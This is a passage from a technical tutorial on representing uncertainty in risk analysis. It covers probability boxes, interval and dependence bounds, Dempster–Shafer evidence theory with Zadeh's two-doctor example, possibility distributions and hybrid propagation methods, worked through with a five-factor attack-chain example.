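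A Bayesian would also object to treating the twelve constants as independent. Suppose someone learns that the first six are all close to 0.9. Most people who had started out ignorant would now expect the seventh to be high as well, but under independence its expected value stays at 0.5, however many of the others turn out to be high. Assuming independence therefore expresses a strong belief about how the constants are related, rather than ignorance. Seaman, Seaman and Stamey (2012), in *Hidden Dangers of Specifying Noninformative Priors*, warn more generally that vague distributions for several inputs can imply a very informative distribution for a quantity calculated from them.

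The remedy is to make the constants dependent, for instance through a shared unknown level. Every row of the table has the same uniform distributions, and only the dependence differs. The third row uses a Gaussian copula.

| Assumption about the twelve constants | Range of the average | Chance it exceeds 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds only | 0 to 1 (certain) | Anything from 0 to 100% |
| Uniform and independent | 0.36 to 0.64 (90%) | 1 in 54 million |
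| Uniform, with correlation 0.5 | 0.16 to 0.84 (90%) | About 2% |
| Uniform, with perfect positive dependence | 0.05 to 0.95 (90%) | 10% |

Most of the false precision therefore came from assuming independence rather than from using uniform distributions, so the example is a weaker argument against using probability to represent ignorance. Ferson concedes that a uniform distribution may be reasonable for a single unknown number, though he thinks it gives overconfident answers in risk analysis.

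It doesn't fully answer the objection, however, because somebody has to choose the correlation, and the chance of exceeding 0.9 ranges from practically zero to 10% depending on that choice. If an expert has a view about whether the constants would all be high together, the analyst should use it. If the analyst enters 0.5 because it is halfway between 0 and 1, the calculation again depends on a belief that nobody holds.

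Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014), in *Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty*, think the case for using only probability is strongest when the person who assesses the risk also makes the decision. A politician who receives an analyst's probabilities may have no idea how little knowledge is behind them. But Flage and colleagues are not convinced that intervals are easier to supply. An analyst who finds one probability arbitrary must now choose a lower and an upper one, and may find both arbitrary. When knowledge is poor, they advise keeping exact probabilities, describing the knowledge behind them, and adding intervals where the information justifies particular limits.

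They also describe a case where experts can use intervals to settle a disagreement. Suppose experts agree on how the probability of an event depends on some quantity and on that quantity's limits, but not on its distribution. If the probability only rises with the quantity, they can all accept the range between the probabilities at the two limits. For the five-factor chain, experts who agreed on how much skill helps an attacker could give a range for each factor without agreeing on how skill is distributed among attackers.

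### When intervals are enough

Intervals work best when the evidence consists of limits. Ferson and colleagues give several examples. Inspectors who find a component working on one visit and broken on the next know only that it failed in between. A laboratory that can't detect a chemical knows only that the concentration is below its detection limit. Sometimes the only limits are theoretical, such as 0 and 1 for a probability. Even these can be useful if the other inputs are known well enough.

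Intervals are also enough when the whole output range falls on one side of the limit. Suppose four factors of the chain were certain to be at most 0.4, and a safeguard were certain to keep the first below 0.039. The product could then be no higher than

$$0.039\times0.4^4=0.000998,$$

which is just under the regulator's limit. Nobody would need to choose a distribution or ask an expert about dependence. If the range straddles the limit, Ferson suggests using the results to find which inputs deserve more study, or deciding within the bounds on other grounds.

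But intervals discard much of what the expert said about the five-factor chain. The interval from 0.1 to 0.4 leaves out the median and the small chance of a value above 0.4, so it doesn't show that five factors of 0.4 are less likely than five of 0.2. If the factors are independent, the chance that all five are 0.4 or higher is about 1 in 3 million. An interval also gives no mean. Keeping the median without specifying the rest of the distribution requires a probability box.

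## Probability boxes

A probability box, or p-box, puts a lower and an upper bound on a cumulative distribution and leaves the curve between them open. Suppose an analyst knows only that a factor lies between 0.1 and 0.4 and has a median of 0.2. The chance that the factor is 0.3 or less is then at least 50%, because half the probability lies at or below 0.2, and it could be as high as 100%. A p-box gives such a range for every value of the factor:

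$$\underline F(x)\;\le\;F(x)\;\le\;\overline F(x)\quad\text{for every }x,$$

where $F$ is the unknown true distribution.

*Sensitivity in Risk Analyses with Uncertain Numbers* (Ferson and Tucker, 2006) describes p-boxes as combining probability theory and interval analysis. If the two bounds coincide, the box is an ordinary distribution and gives the same answers as Monte Carlo sampling. If the analyst knows only a minimum and a maximum, the box gives the same answers as interval arithmetic.

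### Building a box from a few facts

Iskandar (2021), in *Probability Bound Analysis*, gives formulas for the facts that analysts most often have. For a minimum $a$, a maximum $b$ and a median $m$, the bounds are

$$\underline F(x)=\begin{cases}0 & x<m\\ 0.5 & m\le x<b\\ 1 & x\ge b\end{cases}\qquad
\overline F(x)=\begin{cases}0 & x<a\\ 0.5 & a\le x<m\\ 1 & x\ge m.\end{cases}$$

The lower bound describes a factor as large as the facts allow, with half its probability at the median and half at the maximum. The upper bound describes a factor as small as the facts allow, with half its probability at the minimum and half at the median.

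If the analyst knows the mean $\mu$ instead of the median, the bounds are

$$\underline F(x)=\begin{cases}0 & x<\mu\\ \dfrac{x-\mu}{x-a} & \mu\le x<b\\ 1 & x\ge b\end{cases}\qquad
\overline F(x)=\begin{cases}0 & x<a\\ \dfrac{b-\mu}{b-x} & a\le x<\mu\\ 1 & x\ge \mu.\end{cases}$$

The fraction in the lower bound is the smallest probability, $q$, that can lie at or below some $x$ above the mean. This probability lowers the mean most if it all sits at the minimum, $a$, and the rest can sit just above $x$. The mean is then $qa+(1-q)x=\mu$, which gives $q=(x-\mu)/(x-a)$.

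If a factor lies between 0.1 and 0.4 and has a mean of 0.22, the chance that it equals 0.4 is at most 40%, with the other 60% at 0.1. If only the range and a median of 0.2 are known, the limit is 50%. An analyst who knows both the mean and the median can build a box from each and use the tighter bound at each point. The resulting bounds are always valid but may not be the tightest possible. Here they give 40%, but the true maximum is 35%, with half the probability at 0.1 and 15% at 0.2. *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* (2003) reviews ways to combine boxes from several sources, including sources that conflict.

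### From input boxes to an output box

A p-box gives an interval at each percentile instead of the single value a distribution gives, so the analyst works with intervals. The standard algorithm has six steps.

1. Cut the probability scale of each input, from 0 to 1, into slices. The width of a slice is its probability mass.
2. Turn each slice into an interval of input values. For a slice from $c$ to $d$, the interval runs from the value at which $\overline F$ reaches $c$ to the value at which $\underline F$ reaches $d$. Where a bound jumps at the edge of a slice, use the value just inside the slice.
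3. Form cells by taking one slice from each input, in every combination.
4. Find the lowest and highest model output in each cell.
5. Assign a mass to each cell. If the inputs are independent, multiply the masses of its slices.
6. For each output value $y$, add up the masses of the cells whose highest output is at most $y$. This gives the lower bound on the output's cumulative distribution. Adding up the cells whose lowest output is at most $y$ gives the upper bound.

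If some inputs have fully known distributions, the analyst can sample those inputs by Monte Carlo, repeat steps 4 to 6 for each draw and average the bounds.

This calculation can be done by hand with two factors. Suppose each has a minimum of 0.1, a median of 0.2 and a maximum of 0.4. The minimum and maximum are firm limits, unlike the 90% ranges in the five-factor chain. Two slices per factor represent the bounds exactly, because the bounds jump only at a cumulative probability of 0.5. The lower slice becomes the interval 0.1 to 0.2, and the upper slice becomes 0.2 to 0.4.

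| Slice of $x_1$ | Slice of $x_2$ | Lowest product | Highest product | Mass if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Lower | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Lower | Upper | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Upper | Lower | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Upper | Upper | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

The probability that the product exceeds 0.08 is between zero and 0.25, because no cell lies entirely above 0.08 and only the last cell extends above it. In the same table, the median of the product is between 0.02 and 0.08.

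A copula changes only the masses in step 5. For two inputs, the mass of a cell with slices $c_1$ to $d_1$ and $c_2$ to $d_2$ is

$$C(d_1,d_2)-C(c_1,d_2)-C(d_1,c_2)+C(c_1,c_2).$$

With a Gaussian copula and a correlation of 0.5, the last cell has a mass of one third, and the chance of a product above 0.08 is between 0 and 33%.

### When the dependence is unknown

For two inputs with unknown dependence, the bounds follow from the Fréchet bounds for events. If $X$ is at most $x$ and $Y$ is at most $y$, and both are positive, their product is at most $xy$. The probability that both conditions hold is at least $F(x)+G(y)-1$, where $F$ and $G$ are the distributions of $X$ and $Y$. This is true for every way of splitting an output value $z$ into $x\times y$, so the analyst can try them all and keep the best:

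$$\Pr(XY\le z)\;\ge\;\sup_{xy=z}\max\big(F(x)+G(y)-1,\;0\big).$$

In the other direction, a product of at most $z$ requires either $X\le x$ or $Y\le y$, which gives

$$\Pr(XY\le z)\;\le\;\inf_{xy=z}\min\big(F(x)+G(y),\;1\big).$$

For p-boxes, the first formula uses the lower bounds of $F$ and $G$, and the second uses the upper bounds. In the two-factor example, splitting 0.08 into 0.2 × 0.4 gives $0.5+1-1=0.5$. The chance of a product above 0.08 is therefore at most 50%, twice the maximum under independence.

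According to Ferson and colleagues, Kolmogorov first asked what can be known about the distribution of a sum when only the distributions of its terms are known. Makarov published the answer in 1981, and others extended it to products. Williamson and Downs (1990), in *Probabilistic arithmetic. I*, turned these results into numerical methods. The resulting bounds are the tightest possible for two inputs when only their separate distributions are known.

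The next table compares the two-factor box with the lognormal distribution from earlier sections, which has the same median but has 10% of its probability outside the range 0.1 to 0.4.

| Dependence | Chance of a product above 0.08, box | Chance of a product above 0.08, lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 to 25% | 12% |
| Gaussian copula, correlation 0.5 | 0 to 33% | 17% |
| Perfect positive | 0 to 50% | 21% |
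| Unknown | 0 to 50% | 0 to 41% |

The lognormal column shows that perfect positive dependence is not the worst case. Perfect dependence pairs the highest values with each other, which produces some products far above 0.08, but pairing high values with moderate ones can bring more of the products just over 0.08. Ferson and colleagues warn that some writers have mistakenly treated the perfectly dependent result as an upper bound.

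More information about the factors does not always help when dependence is unknown. Suppose the expert adds that each factor has a 25th percentile of 0.15 and a 75th percentile of 0.27. Under independence, the highest possible chance of exceeding 0.08 falls from 25% to 19%. With unknown dependence it stays at 50%, so the analyst would do better to ask about dependence.

### The linear programme

The two-input formulas can become too loose when an analyst applies them repeatedly to a longer model. A linear programme, which finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum subject to linear constraints, deals with all the inputs at once. The cells and their outputs stay as they were, but the masses $p_k$ become unknowns. They must satisfy

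$$p_k\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{k\,:\,k_i=j}p_k=m_{ij}\quad\text{for every input } i \text{ and slice } j,$$

where $m_{ij}$ is the mass of slice $j$ of input $i$ and the sum covers every cell that uses that slice. For the upper bound at $y$, the computer maximises the total mass of the cells whose lowest output is at most $y$. For the lower bound, it minimises the total mass of the cells whose highest output is at most $y$.

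In the two-factor example, the four masses form a two-by-two grid in which each row and column must add up to 0.5. The cell that combines both upper slices can therefore have any mass from 0 to 0.5, which agrees with the formulas. When its mass is 0.5, the two mixed cells are empty. Other points on the output's bounds may require a mass of 0.5 in each mixed cell, so in general no single pattern of dependence produces a whole bound.

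Ferson and colleagues use a division to show why the cells have to be considered together. $X$ is equally likely to lie in each of four intervals: 0 to 1, 0 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4. $Y$ is equally likely to lie in 2 to 5, 4 to 9 or 8 to 9. $X/Y$ is zero only when $X$ is zero, which has a probability of at most 0.5. Six of the twelve cells allow $X/Y$ to be zero, and each cell on its own could have a mass of up to 0.25. Adding these limits gives 1.5, which would wrongly allow $X/Y$ to be zero with certainty. Berleant and Goodman-Strauss's linear programme, published in 1998, finds the correct limit of 0.5 because it makes the masses in each row and column add up to the probability of the corresponding interval.

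### Boxes for the five-factor chain

The expert's three percentiles and the natural limits of a probability, 0 and 1, are enough to build a p-box for each factor. It has four slices:

- 5% of the probability between 0 and 0.1;
- 45% between 0.1 and 0.2;
- 45% between 0.2 and 0.4;
- 5% between 0.4 and 1.

Five factors make $4^5=1{,}024$ cells. If the factors are independent, the chance that the product exceeds the regulator's limit of 0.001 is between 0.3% and 75%, compared with 11% under the lognormal shape. If the dependence is also unknown, the range is an uninformative 0 to 100%.

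If the factors remain lognormal but are no longer assumed independent, the probability that their product exceeds 0.001 lies between 0 and about 67%. The product exceeds 0.001 only when the five factors average at least 0.541 standard deviations above their medians on the logarithmic scale. The top 67% of a normal distribution has exactly this average, so the product cannot exceed 0.001 more than 67% of the time. Irregular patterns of dependence can bring the probability close to 67%, far above the 29% for perfect positive dependence. Applying the two-input formulas repeatedly would give an upper bound of 100%.

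The mean of the product is also an interval. With the percentile boxes and independent factors, it runs from 0.00009 to 0.0036. The usual rule of comparing one expected value with the limit therefore cannot decide whether to approve the system. Iskandar lists several alternatives, such as judging by the worst end, the best end or a weighted average of the two. Here, a regulator who used a weighted average would approve the system only if the worst end had a weight below about a quarter. That weight expresses an attitude to risk, so it cannot be estimated from the data.

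### Implausible curves and fixed families

The 75% comes from a distribution in which each factor has a 45% chance of being exactly 0.2, a 45% chance of being exactly 0.4, a 5% chance of being 0.1, and a 5% chance of being 1. The expert would surely reject this distribution. Ferson and Tucker acknowledge that p-boxes often contain distributions an expert would find far-fetched, because two outer bounds cannot exclude every strange curve that runs between them. They consider this less of a drawback when the concern is the probability of extreme events, but here those distributions determine the answer to the regulator's question.

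An analyst can exclude them by fixing the family of curves and giving its parameters as intervals. Suppose the expert accepts the lognormal shape and its spread of 0.42, but can only place the median of each factor between 0.15 and 0.25. The chance that a factor exceeds 0.4 is then between 1% and 13%. The chance that the product of five independent factors exceeds the regulator's limit is between 0.3% and 49%. The calculation takes only two runs, one with every median at 0.15 and one with every median at 0.25.

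Probability boxes that allow any distribution look the same on a graph as those that allow only one family, but they rest on different assumptions. The formulas for a minimum, maximum and median require no assumption about the distribution's shape. A lognormal box is only as good as the reason for choosing a lognormal, and it can exclude the true distribution if that has a fatter tail. The slicing algorithm discards the family because it allows every curve between the bounds. To keep the family, the analyst can use two loops, as in nested sampling, and vary the parameters in the outer one.

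### Two medical and veterinary examples

Iskandar's 2021 paper reworks a published study of computer-assisted knee replacement. The original study had no trial data for several inputs, including how well the new technique worked. Iskandar represented seven inputs both with conventional beta and gamma distributions and with p-boxes based on the minimum, mean and maximum. With the conventional distributions, the new technique was always worth its cost at a threshold of £30,000 per extra year of healthy life. With p-boxes over the same ranges, there was a small chance that it was not. When he made the ranges ten times wider, the net benefit could be as low as −£600,000. The comparison is not exact, because the original study did not report variances and Iskandar had to assume them for the conventional distributions.

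In that paper he assumed independent inputs. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (Iskandar, 2026), a preprint from June, drops the assumption. In its example, inspectors test ten animals from an imported herd. If they find disease, they destroy the herd, and if they miss it, an outbreak may follow. The p-box for the infection probability has a minimum of 0.0002, a median of 0.0016 and a maximum of 0.0032. The p-box for the cost of an outbreak has a minimum of 5 million, a mean of 10 million and a maximum of 20 million. The test's sensitivity (how often it detects disease) and specificity (how often it clears a healthy animal) have known beta distributions.

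Iskandar ran eleven scenarios with different assumptions about dependence. For comparison, he ran a Monte Carlo analysis with a precise distribution for every input, which gave a median loss between 1.38 and 1.45 million. In every scenario, the p-box's lower bound was 0.31 million for the median loss and zero for the probability of a loss above 3 million. The upper bounds varied, as these six scenarios show.

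| Scenario | Infection and outbreak cost | Sensitivity and specificity | Between the two pairs | Highest median (millions) | Highest chance of a loss above 3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent | Independent | Independent | 2.912 | 0.477 |
| 6 | Gaussian copula | Gaussian copula | Independent | 2.884 | 0.463 |
| 7 | Gaussian copula | Unknown | Independent | 2.884 | 0.462 |
| 8 | Unknown | Gaussian copula | Independent | 3.024 | 0.500 |
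| 9 | Unknown | Unknown | Independent | 2.968 | 0.500 |
| 10 | Independent | Gaussian copula | Unknown | 3.080 | 0.525 |

The effect of dependence looks modest next to that of the input boxes, although Iskandar concludes that it was material. Across all eleven scenarios, the highest median ranged only from 2.86 to 3.08 million, and the highest chance of a large loss from 0.46 to 0.53. Replacing precise distributions with boxes turned a median of about 1.4 million into a range from 0.31 to roughly 3 million. In this model, better evidence about infection rates and outbreak costs would probably narrow the results more than better evidence about dependence.

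Scenario 9 also has an anomalous result. It allows any dependence between sensitivity and specificity, including the Gaussian copula that scenario 8 assumes, so its exact range must be at least as wide as that of scenario 8. Yet its highest median is lower, at 2.968 million compared with 3.024 million. Numerical error is the most likely explanation. Scenarios 6 to 9 share one Monte Carlo specification, but their Monte Carlo medians run from 1.378 to 1.432 million, a spread of about 4%. The p-box medians are all multiples of 0.028 million, which suggests that Iskandar read them off a grid with steps of that size. The gap between scenarios 8 and 9 would then be two steps, and the whole spread across the eleven scenarios only eight steps, so small differences between scenarios may not be real. Anyone who uses the method can run the same check, because relaxing an assumption should never narrow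 the range.

### The cost of computing with boxes

The herd model has four uncertain inputs. Dividing each into 20 slices makes 160,000 cells, and scenario 10 needs a separate linear programme, with 160,000 unknown masses, for each bound at each output value. Iskandar calculates that 20 inputs with only five slices each would make $5^{20}$, or about 95 trillion, cells. A computer that handled a million cells a second would take about three years. It must also search each cell for its lowest and highest outputs, and if other inputs have known distributions, it must repeat the searches for every Monte Carlo draw.

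A model with a known formula can require much less computation. To multiply 20 independent factors, the analyst can multiply two boxes, cut the result into 100 slices again, multiply by the next box, and so on. This takes 19 multiplications of 10,000 cells each, or 190,000 cells in total. The bounds remain valid if the analyst rounds each new slice outwards. They may be wider than necessary if an input appears more than once in the formula, for the same reason as in interval arithmetic.

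When the analyst cannot use a program's code, Iskandar suggests evaluating only some of the cells, spreading the work over many processors, or replacing the model with a fast approximation. In the herd model he evaluates each cell only at its 16 corners. As with intervals, this would miss a peak inside the cell. Ferson and Tucker point out that sampling gives up the guarantee that the bounds enclose the true distribution, because the worst output may lie at a point the analyst did not sample.

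## Evidence theory, possibility distributions and hybrid methods

The p-boxes for the five-factor chain started from one expert's percentiles. An analyst may instead have several experts who each give only an interval. Suppose three experts, whom the analyst trusts equally, put the same factor at 0.05 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.6. The first range implies that the factor is below 0.15, the third implies that it is above 0.15, and the second is consistent with either.

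Evidence theory can record that undecided answer without splitting it. It is also called Dempster–Shafer theory, after Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, the statisticians who developed it.

### Masses, belief and plausibility

The analyst gives each expert's interval a weight, or mass, of one third. In general, a mass function $m$ assigns numbers between 0 and 1 to sets of possible values, and these numbers add up to 1. The belief in a claim $A$ is the total mass of the sets that lie entirely inside $A$. Its plausibility is the total mass of the sets that overlap $A$ at all:

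$$\mathrm{Bel}(A)=\sum_{B\subseteq A}m(B),\qquad \mathrm{Pl}(A)=\sum_{B\cap A\neq\varnothing}m(B).$$

Only the range from 0.2 to 0.6 lies entirely above 0.15, so the claim that the factor exceeds 0.15 has a belief of 1/3. The range from 0.1 to 0.3 also lies partly above 0.15, so the plausibility is 2/3. Spreading each expert's mass evenly over their range would give a single probability of 58%, but no expert said that the values in their range were equally likely.

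*Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Sentz and Ferson, 2002) gives an example of a system failure that any of three components could have caused. An expert on component A assigns a probability of 0.3 to A having caused it and knows nothing about B and C. The principle of insufficient reason would split the remaining 0.7 equally, giving B and C 0.35 each. Evidence theory can instead assign the 0.7 to the set {B, C} without dividing it, which gives B and C each a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.7. Sentz and Ferson also doubt that someone who supports a claim to degree 0.3 must support its opposite to degree 0.7. If the expert has some evidence that A was responsible and none that it wasn't, the 0.7 can go to the set of all three components, which gives A a belief of 0.3 and a plausibility of 1.

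One way to interpret a mass of one third is to compare the evidence with a randomly coded message, as Denœux (2020) describes. A sender picks one of three codebooks at random. Depending on the book, the message means that the factor is between 0.05 and 0.1, between 0.1 and 0.3, or between 0.2 and 0.6. A receiver who doesn't know which book was picked is in the same position as the analyst. Giving the experts equal weights then means assuming that the analyst should rely on exactly one of them, and that each is equally likely to be the right one.

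### Passing masses through a model

Masses go through a model in the same way as the slices of a p-box. Suppose the three experts give the same three ranges for every factor of the five-factor chain, and the analyst treats the factors as independent. Taking one range per factor gives $3^5=243$ combinations, each with a mass of 1/243. One of them has 0.05 to 0.1 for the first factor, 0.1 to 0.3 for the next three and 0.2 to 0.6 for the last. Its product lies between

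$$0.05\times0.1^3\times0.2=0.00001\quad\text{and}\quad 0.1\times0.3^3\times0.6=0.0016,$$

so it could be on either side of the regulator's limit of 0.001.

The highest product is above the limit in 147 of the 243 combinations. The lowest product is never above it, because even five factors of 0.2 give only 0.00032. The claim that the attack exceeds the limit therefore has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 60%. The belief of 0 means that no combination of the experts' ranges guarantees a product above the limit, not that the attack is probably safe.

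If the analyst keeps each expert's five ranges together instead of mixing ranges from different experts, only three combinations remain. Two of them extend above the limit, so the plausibility rises to 67%.

A p-box follows directly from the masses. Roy and Balch explain that its lower and upper bounds are the belief and plausibility of the claim that the quantity is at most $x$, for every $x$. The conversion preserves the bounds on the chance of exceeding a limit, but it can lose other information. Suppose one expert puts a factor between 0.1 and 0.4 and another, equally credible, puts it between 0.2 and 0.3. The claim that the factor is between 0.2 and 0.3 has a belief of 1/2. But the p-box made from these ranges also allows a distribution with half its probability at 0.15 and half at 0.35, so the belief computed from the p-box alone would be 0.

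### Combining sources with Dempster's rule

So far, the analyst has combined the experts' judgments by averaging them. Dempster's rule is the better-known method in evidence theory, and people sometimes reject the whole theory because of it. But propagation requires only masses, which the analyst can obtain with or without Dempster's rule.

Dempster's rule multiplies the masses of two sources and places each product on the intersection of the two sets:

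$$m_{12}(A)=\frac{1}{1-K}\sum_{B\cap C=A}m_1(B)\,m_2(C),\qquad K=\sum_{B\cap C=\varnothing}m_1(B)\,m_2(C).$$

$K$ is the conflict, the mass that falls on pairs of sets with nothing in common. The rule discards this mass and rescales the rest to sum to 1.

When sources agree, the rule strengthens their conclusion. Suppose one reviewer gives a mass of 0.8 to the claim that a factor is below 0.3, another gives the same claim 0.6, and both leave the rest uncommitted. The combined belief is $1-0.2\times0.4=0.92$. This is reasonable if the reviewers worked from separate evidence, but if both relied on the same test results, the rule counts those results twice.

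Dempster's rule cannot combine the three experts' ranges from the earlier example, because 0.05 to 0.1 and 0.2 to 0.6 have no value in common. All the mass is therefore in conflict, so $K$ is 1 and the formula divides by zero.

### Zadeh's example

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed that the rule can also go wrong when the conflict is almost, but not quite, total. Zadeh (1986), in *A simple view of the Dempster-Shafer theory of evidence*, discusses two doctors who examine the same patient. One gives meningitis a probability of 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01. The other gives concussion 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01. The doctors agree only on the tumour, and that agreement has a mass of $0.01\times0.01=0.0001$. The other 0.9999 is conflict. After rescaling, the belief in a tumour is

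$$\frac{0.0001}{1-0.9999}=1.$$

The rule makes the patient certain to have the disease that both doctors thought very unlikely.

One defence of the rule is that the fault lies in the inputs. The first doctor gave concussion a probability of exactly zero, and the second did the same for meningitis. If both doctors are completely reliable, a tumour is the only possible diagnosis. If each doctor had moved 0.001 from the 0.99 to the disease they excluded, the rule would have given the tumour about 5% and the other two diseases 48% each. Experts who give a disease zero probability rarely mean that it is impossible, so this defence explains the result but doesn't make the rule much safer to use.

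Daniel attributes much of the confusion about combining beliefs to misunderstandings about whether the sources are independent, how reliable they are, and what conflict between them means. The two doctors in Zadeh's example contradict each other so flatly that they can hardly both be reliable, so one could say that the example breaks the conditions of Dempster's rule. Dezert, Tchamova and Han tried to rule out this defence by building an electronic circuit in which two independent and equally reliable sources behave as in the example. They report that their measurements clearly contradict Dempster's rule. A defender could still object that any such circuit must build in a way of settling disagreements, and that the experiment tests only that way.

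Another defence keeps Dempster's rule and changes the model. *Zadeh Example*, a guide to a software package for belief functions, rewrites the case as a small network of linked claims. Dempster's rule then gives a realistic answer, the same one as the disjunctive rule. The disjunctive rule places each product of masses on the union of the two sets instead of their intersection.

The alternatives differ mainly in how they handle conflict. Yager's rule moves the conflicting mass to the full set of possibilities, treating it as ignorance. Discounting moves part of each source's mass to the full set before applying Dempster's rule. The table shows the results of these rules for the two doctors.

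| Rule | Tumour: belief | Tumour: plausibility | Meningitis: belief | Meningitis: plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dempster, after discounting each doctor by 10% | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Yager | 0.0001 | 1 | 0 | 0.9999 |
| Disjunctive | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Averaging | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.495 | 0.495 |

Another option is to omit the rescaling, which leaves the conflict visible. Pichon and Denœux (2010) defend this version of the rule in *The Unnormalized Dempster's Rule of Combination*. In Zadeh's example, it leaves a mass of 0.9999 on the empty set, a sign that something is wrong with the sources or the list of diseases.

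The choice of rule for combining sources depends on how they could be wrong. Dempster's rule is suitable when every source is correct, and the disjunctive rule when at least one is. Averaging treats one source, picked at random, as correct. When experts disagree about a factor in a risk model, averaging is usually the easiest rule to defend, because the analyst has little reason to think they are all correct and their evidence often overlaps.

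### Possibility distributions and their cuts

A single expert may be able to give several ranges, each wider than the last and given with more confidence. A possibility distribution represents such a set of nested intervals. Denœux notes that Zadeh proposed possibility theory independently, shortly after Dempster–Shafer theory appeared.

A possibility distribution is a function $\pi(x)$ that equals 1 at the values the expert finds most plausible and falls to 0 at values the expert rules out. The area under it need not be 1, as it must be for a probability density. The cut at level $\alpha$ is the set of values with $\pi(x)\ge\alpha$, and the expert is confident to degree $1-\alpha$ that this set contains the true value.

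Suppose an expert is sure that a factor lies between 0.1 and 0.4 and finds 0.2 most plausible. With straight lines between these points, the cut at level $\alpha$ is

$$[\,0.1+0.1\alpha,\;0.4-0.2\alpha\,].$$

At level 0 the interval is the full range, at 0.5 it runs from 0.15 to 0.3, and at 1 it is the single value 0.2. The possibility of a claim is the maximum of $\pi$ over the values that satisfy it. The claim that the factor exceeds 0.3 has a possibility of 0.5, which is an upper limit on its probability. A triangular probability distribution with the same three numbers would give a 17% chance of exceeding 0.3.

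Possibility theory is a special case of evidence theory, because when the intervals that carry mass are nested, their plausibilities equal these possibilities. The nesting limits what an expert can express. The expert in the five-factor chain put 5% of the probability below 0.1 and 5% above 0.4. A possibility distribution can represent 90% confidence in the range from 0.1 to 0.4, but it must then allow a probability of up to 10% on either side.

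### The hybrid method

Some inputs to a risk model are backed by good data, while others depend on an expert's rough ranges. Guyonnet, Baudrit and Dubois, who worked on the risks of contaminated land, developed a method for models with both kinds of input.

1. Give a probability distribution to each input that has enough data, and a possibility distribution to each of the others.
2. Draw one value of each probabilistic input at random, as in Monte Carlo sampling.
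3. Choose a level $\alpha$ and take the cut of every possibilistic input at that level.
4. Find the lowest and highest outputs, keeping the drawn values fixed and letting the other inputs range over their cuts.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for levels from 0 to 1, which gives a set of nested output intervals for that draw.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for $N$ draws. With $L$ evenly spaced levels, each interval has a mass of $1/(NL)$.
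7. For any claim about the output, add up the masses of the intervals inside it to get the belief, and the masses of those that overlap it to get the plausibility.

A case with three factors can be worked by hand. The first factor is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, and the other two have the possibility distribution just described. Two cuts are enough to show the method. The cut at 0 represents all levels up to 0.5, and the cut at 0.5 represents the levels above it, so each cut is at least as wide as those it represents.

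| First factor | Cut of the other two | Lowest product | Highest product | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 to 0.3 | 0.00225 | 0.009 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.005 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 to 0.3 | 0.01125 | 0.045 | 0.25 |

The belief that the product exceeds 0.01 is 0.25, from the last row, and the plausibility is 0.75, from every row except the second. With very many cuts, this interval narrows to 0.29–0.71, and its remaining width comes from the experts' ranges.

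The number of interval calculations doesn't grow with the number of possibilistic inputs, because all of these inputs use the same level in each calculation. A thousand draws with ten levels require 10,000 calculations whether the model has two possibilistic inputs or twenty, although each calculation gets harder with more inputs.

### What independence means

In ordinary probability theory, several definitions of independence are equivalent. Ferson, Joslyn and colleagues explain in *Summary from the epistemic uncertainty workshop* that these definitions are no longer equivalent when probabilities are known only within bounds, and describe four versions of independence that matter for risk analysis.

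To illustrate the difference, suppose that for each of two safeguards we assign a mass of 0.5 to "it works" and 0.5 to "it works or fails", based on the evidence, so that each safeguard's probability of failure is anywhere from 0 to 0.5.

- **Strong independence** means that each safeguard has its own fixed failure probability and that the failures are independent in the ordinary sense.
- **Repetition independence** adds that both safeguards have the same failure probability.
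- **Epistemic independence** means that learning what happened to one safeguard leaves the analyst's bounds for the other unchanged.
- **Random-set independence** means that the analyst multiplies the masses, as in the 243 combinations for the five-factor chain.

The highest possible probability of two claims depends on the version.

| Claim | Repetition | Strong | Epistemic | Random-set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
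| Exactly one safeguard fails | 50% | 50% | 67% | 75% |
| The second fails and the first works | 25% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Random-set independence gives 75% for exactly one failure because a quarter of the mass falls on the combination in which either safeguard could fail. Within that combination, the calculation allows any relationship between the failures, including one safeguard failing exactly when the other works. Multiplying the masses therefore doesn't guarantee that the quantities themselves are independent. The result errs on the side of caution, but if an analyst knows that the failures are independent, the calculation ignores some of that information.

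The hybrid method uses one level for all the possibilistic inputs, which assumes that the experts' levels of confidence are tied together. A combination therefore never pairs one expert's narrow range with another's wide one. The inputs can still take any values within their cuts, so the method doesn't assume that high values go together. Drawing a separate level for each input instead gives random-set independence. In the three-factor case with very many cuts, neither choice is always more cautious.

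| Claim | One shared level | Separate levels |
|---|---|---|
| Product exceeds 0.005 | 50% to 94% | 50% to 99% |
| Product exceeds 0.01 | 29% to 71% | 31% to 66% |

The order of the loops also matters, and Roy and Balch compare two ways to combine random inputs with intervals. If the interval describes a fixed unknown constant, or a quantity independent of the random inputs, the analyst should fix its value in an outer loop and sample the random inputs inside, as in nested sampling. If the quantity's dependence on the random inputs is unknown, the analyst should draw the random inputs first and let the quantity vary over its interval for each draw, as the hybrid method does.

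Suppose a factor is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, and the analyst multiplies it by a constant between 0.1 and 0.4. The probability that the product lies between 0.03 and 0.06 is at most 50%, because no single constant puts both products in that band. With the random draw in the outer loop, the plausibility is 100%, because the constant can be 0.35 when the factor is 0.1 and 0.11 when the factor is 0.5. Both loop orders give the same bounds on the chance that a product exceeds a limit, because the same end of the interval is the worst case for every draw.

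### The Sandia challenge problems

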